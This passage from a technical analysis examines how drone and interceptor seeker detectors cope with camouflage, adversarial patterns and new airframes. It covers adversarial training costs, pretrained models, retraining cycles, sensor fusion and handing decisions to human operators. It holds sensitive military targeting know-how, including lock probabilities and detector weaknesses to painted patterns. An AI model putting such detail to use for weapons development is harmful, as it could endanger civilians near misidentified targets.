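On the two unseen datasets, the detectors found 25 to 38 per cent of the drones, and 45 to 63 per cent of their detections were wrong. These detectors had already trained on some real images, so the figures do not show how well training on synthetic images alone works.

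Pandat and colleagues conclude that SimD3 improves generalisation, but they did not train a detector on the real dataset alone for comparison, so their results don't show what the synthetic images contributed. The tables support a narrower claim, that the modified detector does better than the standard one. The detector that Wisniewski and colleagues trained only on synthetic images was similarly uneven across real datasets.

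Pandat and colleagues included birds so that detectors could learn to tell them from drones, but they do not report how often the detectors confused the two. A developer could render civilian aircraft for the same purpose, but would need to measure how often the detector confused them with targets to know whether false locks had fallen.

Developers also need to know what a new aircraft looks like before they can render it. A clear photograph or a wreck may be enough, so synthetic images can shorten the wait for training images after an aircraft appears. Until it appears, developers can only guess at its shape.

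### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, a simulated attacker takes part in the training. For each image, software searches for the permitted change that most increases the network's error, and the training then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed image. The developer is trying to find

min over θ of the average over all images of [ max over δ in Δ of loss(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

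θ is the network's weights, *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label, δ is a change to the image, and Δ is the set of permitted changes. The loss is a number that grows as the network's output gets worse. The attacker chooses δ to maximize the loss, and the developer chooses θ to minimize that maximum.

The choice of Δ limits what this training can achieve. If Δ contains only small changes to individual pixels, training never exposes the network to a large patch, let alone a new airframe.

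The training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss for 186 image classifiers by comparing them with ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

| Image collection and permitted change | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack | Average change from ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small change to every pixel | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points |
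| CIFAR-10, small total change | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, small change to every pixel | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points |
| ImageNet, small change to every pixel | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes. For about half the models, Bunzel estimated the ordinary accuracy from a related design. Counting only the models with an exact match narrows the range of average accuracy losses to between 4 and 14 points. Compared with the best ordinary model on each collection, the average losses were 8 to 29 points, but part of that gap comes from better designs and more training data.

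Under the 4-in-5 confirmation rule from the toy example, with independent frames, a 10-point fall in the detection rate, from 0.9 to 0.8, reduces the seeker's chance of a lock by 18 points, from 0.92 to 0.74.

Whether this is worth paying depends on how often the weapon meets a computed pattern. Suppose an ordinary detector finds 90 per cent of plain aircraft and 10 per cent of camouflaged ones, while a hardened one finds 80 and 55 per cent. Hardening gains 45 points on camouflaged aircraft and loses 10 on plain ones, so it pays only if more than about 18 per cent of the aircraft are camouflaged:

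0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45) = 0.18

Nothing published about the war in Ukraine suggests that computed patterns are anywhere near that common.

There is less evidence for detectors than for classifiers, but it also suggests that adversarial training lowers accuracy. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that every adversarial training scheme for detectors in its review of earlier work did so. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) cites one hardening method that reduced a detector's mAP on ordinary images by 36 per cent.

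Training against one kind of attack often gives little protection against others. *LipSSD* (2026) notes that adversarial training for detectors usually depends on a particular attack objective and a limit on the size of the change, which may make it less useful against other attacks. An opponent who knows the defence can also design attacks to defeat it, and Zheng and colleagues found that such attacks could bypass many of the patch-removing programs. PAD, which held up relatively well, took about 30 seconds per image, longer than an interceptor's whole final approach. In tests with printed patches, it also tended to mistake people for patches.

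### Large pretrained models

Another way to prepare for unfamiliar targets is to start with a model already trained on a very wide range of ordinary pictures. Two recent studies, which share several researchers at the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested such models on military vehicles.

In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested six versions of YOLO and two transformer-based detectors. The test set contained 3,316 frames of people, civilian vehicles and military vehicles from 80 videos. It has never been public, so none of the models could have trained on it. Without further training, the best model had an average precision of 29.3 out of 100.

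Part of this low score comes from how the test counts a detection. Some detectors found a tank but scored lower because their box left out the barrel and so didn't match the labelled box. But this doesn't explain the results for small objects seen from the air, where no model scored above 10 on a stricter version of the measure.

Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is "still crucial". In their tests, off-the-shelf models were not good enough, at least for ground vehicles and people. But they did not train any model on military images, so they can't say how much that would improve the scores.

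van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, did compare versions with and without such training. They gave a CLIP model close-up photographs of 18 types of military vehicle and asked it to name the type. They then covered growing parts of each picture with grey bars, blocks or specks imitating rain and snow. Their robustness score is the model's average accuracy over all levels of covering, divided by its accuracy on clear pictures. Multiplying the two published figures recovers the average accuracy itself.

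| Version of the model | Accuracy on clear pictures | Robustness score | Average accuracy over all levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 55.6% | 65.1% | 36% |
| Only the final layer trained on the vehicles | 84.0% | 57.7% | 48% |
| Whole model trained on the vehicles | 93.3% | 62.9% | 59% |

The paper reports that the fully trained model was less robust than the untrained one, as measured by the share of its own accuracy that each model kept. But the fully trained model was at least as accurate as the untrained one at every level of simulated snow, and much more accurate on average over all kinds of covering. It would be the better of the two for a seeker that has to recognise a target.

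The score does show that tests on clear pictures overstate a trained model's accuracy more than an untrained model's. With only its final layer trained, the model was 28 points more accurate than the untrained version on clear pictures but 6 points less accurate when simulated snow covered 30 per cent of the image. The study used only about 30 test pictures per vehicle type and ran each test once, so small differences mean little.

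Model size mattered here too. Without any training on the vehicles, the largest model, with 1.88 billion weights, correctly named 88.5 per cent of the clear pictures, while the smallest in the same family, with 90 million, named 70.5 per cent. These figures are much higher than those from Liezenga and colleagues, probably mainly because naming a vehicle that fills the picture is much easier than finding one in a wide scene.

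### The cycle of repainting and retraining

None of these remedies covers every future appearance, so developers have to keep retraining as targets change. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) formally defines this problem. Its definition allows a model a higher error rate for a fixed period after each new attack appears, then requires a lower error rate against every attack known so far.

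A simple calculation shows why the length of the recovery matters. Suppose an opponent changes the paint every *T* days and the developer needs *R* days to recover, with *R* no longer than *T*. If the miss rate is *m*(new) until the recovery and *m*(known) after it, the average over time is

*m*(known) + (*R*/*T*) × [*m*(new) − *m*(known)]

In an invented example, a detector misses 60 per cent of targets in new paint and 5 per cent in known paint. If the opponent changes the paint every 40 days and the detector takes 10 days to recover, the average miss rate is 19 per cent. Halving the recovery time reduces the average to 12 per cent. Preparing the detector better, so that it misses only 30 per cent of newly painted targets, reduces it to 11 per cent. If recovery takes longer than the opponent needs to change the paint, the developer never catches up.

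Recovery can't start until someone notices that the detector is missing a new aircraft. The detector doesn't record the aircraft it misses, so a collection made from its own reports will leave out the examples it most needs. Somebody has to find them in the full video, in pilots' reports or through an OOD monitor. A new aircraft may also have been filmed on very few flights. A shared collection such as the Brave1 Dataroom can spread that footage quickly, but the amount of footage is still limited by the number of encounters.

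The next step is labelling the images. Wang and colleagues, who work on civilian traffic cameras, write that raw aerial footage is plentiful but a typical site yields only hundreds of labelled images, because people have to mark each one by hand. Labelling can still be quick, since one person spending ten seconds a frame can mark 5,000 frames in about 14 hours. But a distant aircraft a few pixels wide is hard to identify, and a mistaken label teaches the detector the wrong thing.

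The developer then has to retest the network on the new type, the old types and aircraft it should not target. A company under attack will be tempted to shorten this step, but remote updates, such as those SkyFall can send, would deliver a faulty network as quickly as a good one.

The time an opponent needs to make a change varies more. A crew can probably repaint a truck in a day, which gives the opponent an advantage. A new airframe takes design work, factory tooling and flight tests, so developers usually have more time between changes, although retraining for a new airframe may take more examples than retraining for new paint.

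### Forgetting older types

Training a network further on new images can make it worse at what it did before. Dai and colleagues found that continuing to train an image classifier only against the newest attack weakened its resistance to earlier ones.

Liezenga and colleagues found a similar effect on military images. Further training on VisDrone, a collection of civilian scenes filmed from drones, raised their models' scores on aerial views but lowered them on ground views.

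| Model | Air, before | Air, after | Ground, before | Ground, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11, largest version | 13.3 | 18.8 | 26.7 | 10.6 |
| RT-DETR, largest version | 18.7 | 25.8 | 29.7 | 21.9 |

The air footage came from France and the ground footage from Norway, so the two differed in more than viewpoint. Still, a developer who checked only the new viewpoint would have approved both updates.

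Forgetting can cancel the benefit of retraining because older types stay in use. Suppose 10 per cent of targets are a new type, and retraining raises its detection rate from 30 to 90 per cent but lowers the rate for older types from 95 to 88. The overall rate gains 6 points from the new type and loses 6.3 from the older ones, so the weapon detects slightly fewer targets than before.

Training again from the start on all the images would avoid most of this, but it takes longer and so lengthens the grace period. Mixing old examples into the new training is cheaper. Dai and colleagues also propose a penalty during training, based on a bound on the difference between a model's losses under two attacks:

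*L*₁ − *L*₂ ≤ *M* × average over images of [*d*₁(*x*) + *d*₂(*x*)] + *D*

*L*₁ and *L*₂ are the losses, and *d*₁(*x*) and *d*₂(*x*) are the furthest each attack can move the network's raw scores for image *x*. *M* is a constant that depends on the loss function, and *D* allows for the limited number of images. If neither attack can move the scores far, the network cannot be much worse against one than against the other. Penalising large movements in the scores raised the share of images that a model classified correctly under every attack in a sequence by about 5.5 percentage points.

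The bound applies to attacks that alter an existing picture. A picture of a Geran-5 is not an altered picture of a Geran-2, so the theorem does not guarantee that a network trained on the new airframe will still recognize the old one. Only testing the network on the old airframe can show whether it does.

### The price of a broader class

Developers could reduce the need for retraining by broadening the target class so that the seeker accepts anything roughly like an attack drone. The seeker would then miss fewer new designs, but it might also accept more civilian and friendly aircraft.

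A seeker that accepts a broader class of targets can be acceptable in one place and dangerous in another. As an invented example, suppose the broader class raises the share of new attack drones that the seeker accepts from 30 to 80 per cent, and the share of light civilian or friendly aircraft from 1 to 5 per cent. Near the front, where it might meet 100 new drones and 10 other aircraft, it would accept 50 more drones and, on average, 0.4 more of the other aircraft. Far behind the front, with 10 new drones and 500 other aircraft, it would accept 5 more drones and 20 more of the other aircraft.

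Liezenga and colleagues had to merge tanks, military trucks, cars and buses into a single "vehicle" class because their civilian training images had no military labels. They note that a human operator would then have to judge whether a detected vehicle was a threat. The merged class also made it impossible to measure how often the models would have marked a civilian vehicle as a target.

The experiments described earlier measured only some of these errors. In the thermal study by Lenhard and colleagues, the detector that missed the fewest drones also had by far the highest share of false detections. In the microphone study by Reuter and colleagues, broader training helped the detector find more drones but roughly doubled its false alarms on everyday sounds. Neither study measured how often a detector accepted light aircraft or friendly drones, the errors that matter most here. A developer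 who reports only how many more targets a broader seeker finds therefore leaves out any increase in false detections.

### A second kind of sensor

A second sensor can help if its failures differ from the camera's. Stripes that confuse a detector in visible light may hardly show in a thermal image, and a radar can measure speed whatever colour the target is.

How much a second sensor helps depends on how the software combines the two sensors' results. Suppose each sensor recognises 90 per cent of real targets and wrongly accepts 5 per cent of other objects, and that their errors are independent.

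| Rule | Real targets accepted | Other objects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 90% | 5% |
| Both sensors must agree | 81% | 0.25% |
| Either sensor is enough | 99% | 9.75% |

Requiring both sensors to agree reduces false locks but increases missed locks, and accepting a lock from either sensor does the reverse. A developer has to choose which kind of error to reduce, as with a confidence threshold.

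Errors from different sensors are rarely independent. Fog, long range and a cluttered background can impair a camera and a thermal sensor together. A new airframe is also unfamiliar to both if each relies on a network trained only on older types. Measuring speed does not require training on the airframe, but slow attack drones and light aircraft can fly at similar speeds. Many civilian aircraft broadcast their identity by radio, which helps prevent false locks on them, but many small drones do not. Each extra sensor also adds weight and cost to a weapon that crews may need in large numbers.

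### Refusing to engage, and handing the decision back

A weapon can also break off when its software is unsure. Some systems do this when an image looks altered or unfamiliar, but they also reject some ordinary images. The rule in *Learning to Verify* (2026), which tries to catch computed attacks on small photographs, rejected 5.1 to 5.6 per cent of unaltered ones. If a seeker's software rejected 5.3 per cent of frames at random, a detection rate of 0.90 per frame would fall to 0.85, and the chance of a lock under the 4-in-5 rule would fall from 0.92 to 0.84.

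Refusal protects people near a wrongly chosen object, but its other consequences depend on the weapon's job. If an attack weapon breaks off and comes down somewhere safe, its owner loses the weapon and the opportunity to strike, whereas if an interceptor breaks off, the drone it was chasing may reach a city. A second interceptor may make refusal acceptable, but only if the first breaks off early enough and the second uses different software, since the same software would probably refuse again.

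A person can often identify an object that confuses the software, such as a familiar truck in strange paint. But handing over to a person only helps if the video link works, so jamming can rule this out just when the weapon depends most on its own recognition.

Time is the other limit. Suppose a person needs five seconds to look at the picture, decide and respond. An interceptor flying at 300 kilometres an hour behind a Geran-2 closes at about 32 metres per second, so the software has to request help at 160 metres. At that distance, an aircraft 2.5 metres across is 11 pixels wide in the decal study's simulated camera. If the interceptor meets a Geran-5 head-on, they close at 250 metres per second, and the request has to come at 1,250 metres, when the same aircraft is little more than one pixel wide and too small to recognise.

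Moving the decision earlier gives the person more time but less information. A pilot who checks the silhouette first, as in the SkyFall test, needs a slow chase and a good link. An operator who commands the strike before the weapon has recognised anything, as Fedorov describes, has to judge by the target's movements. A person could still be able to cancel until the end, but would have very little time to do so in a head-on approach with a two-second view of the target.
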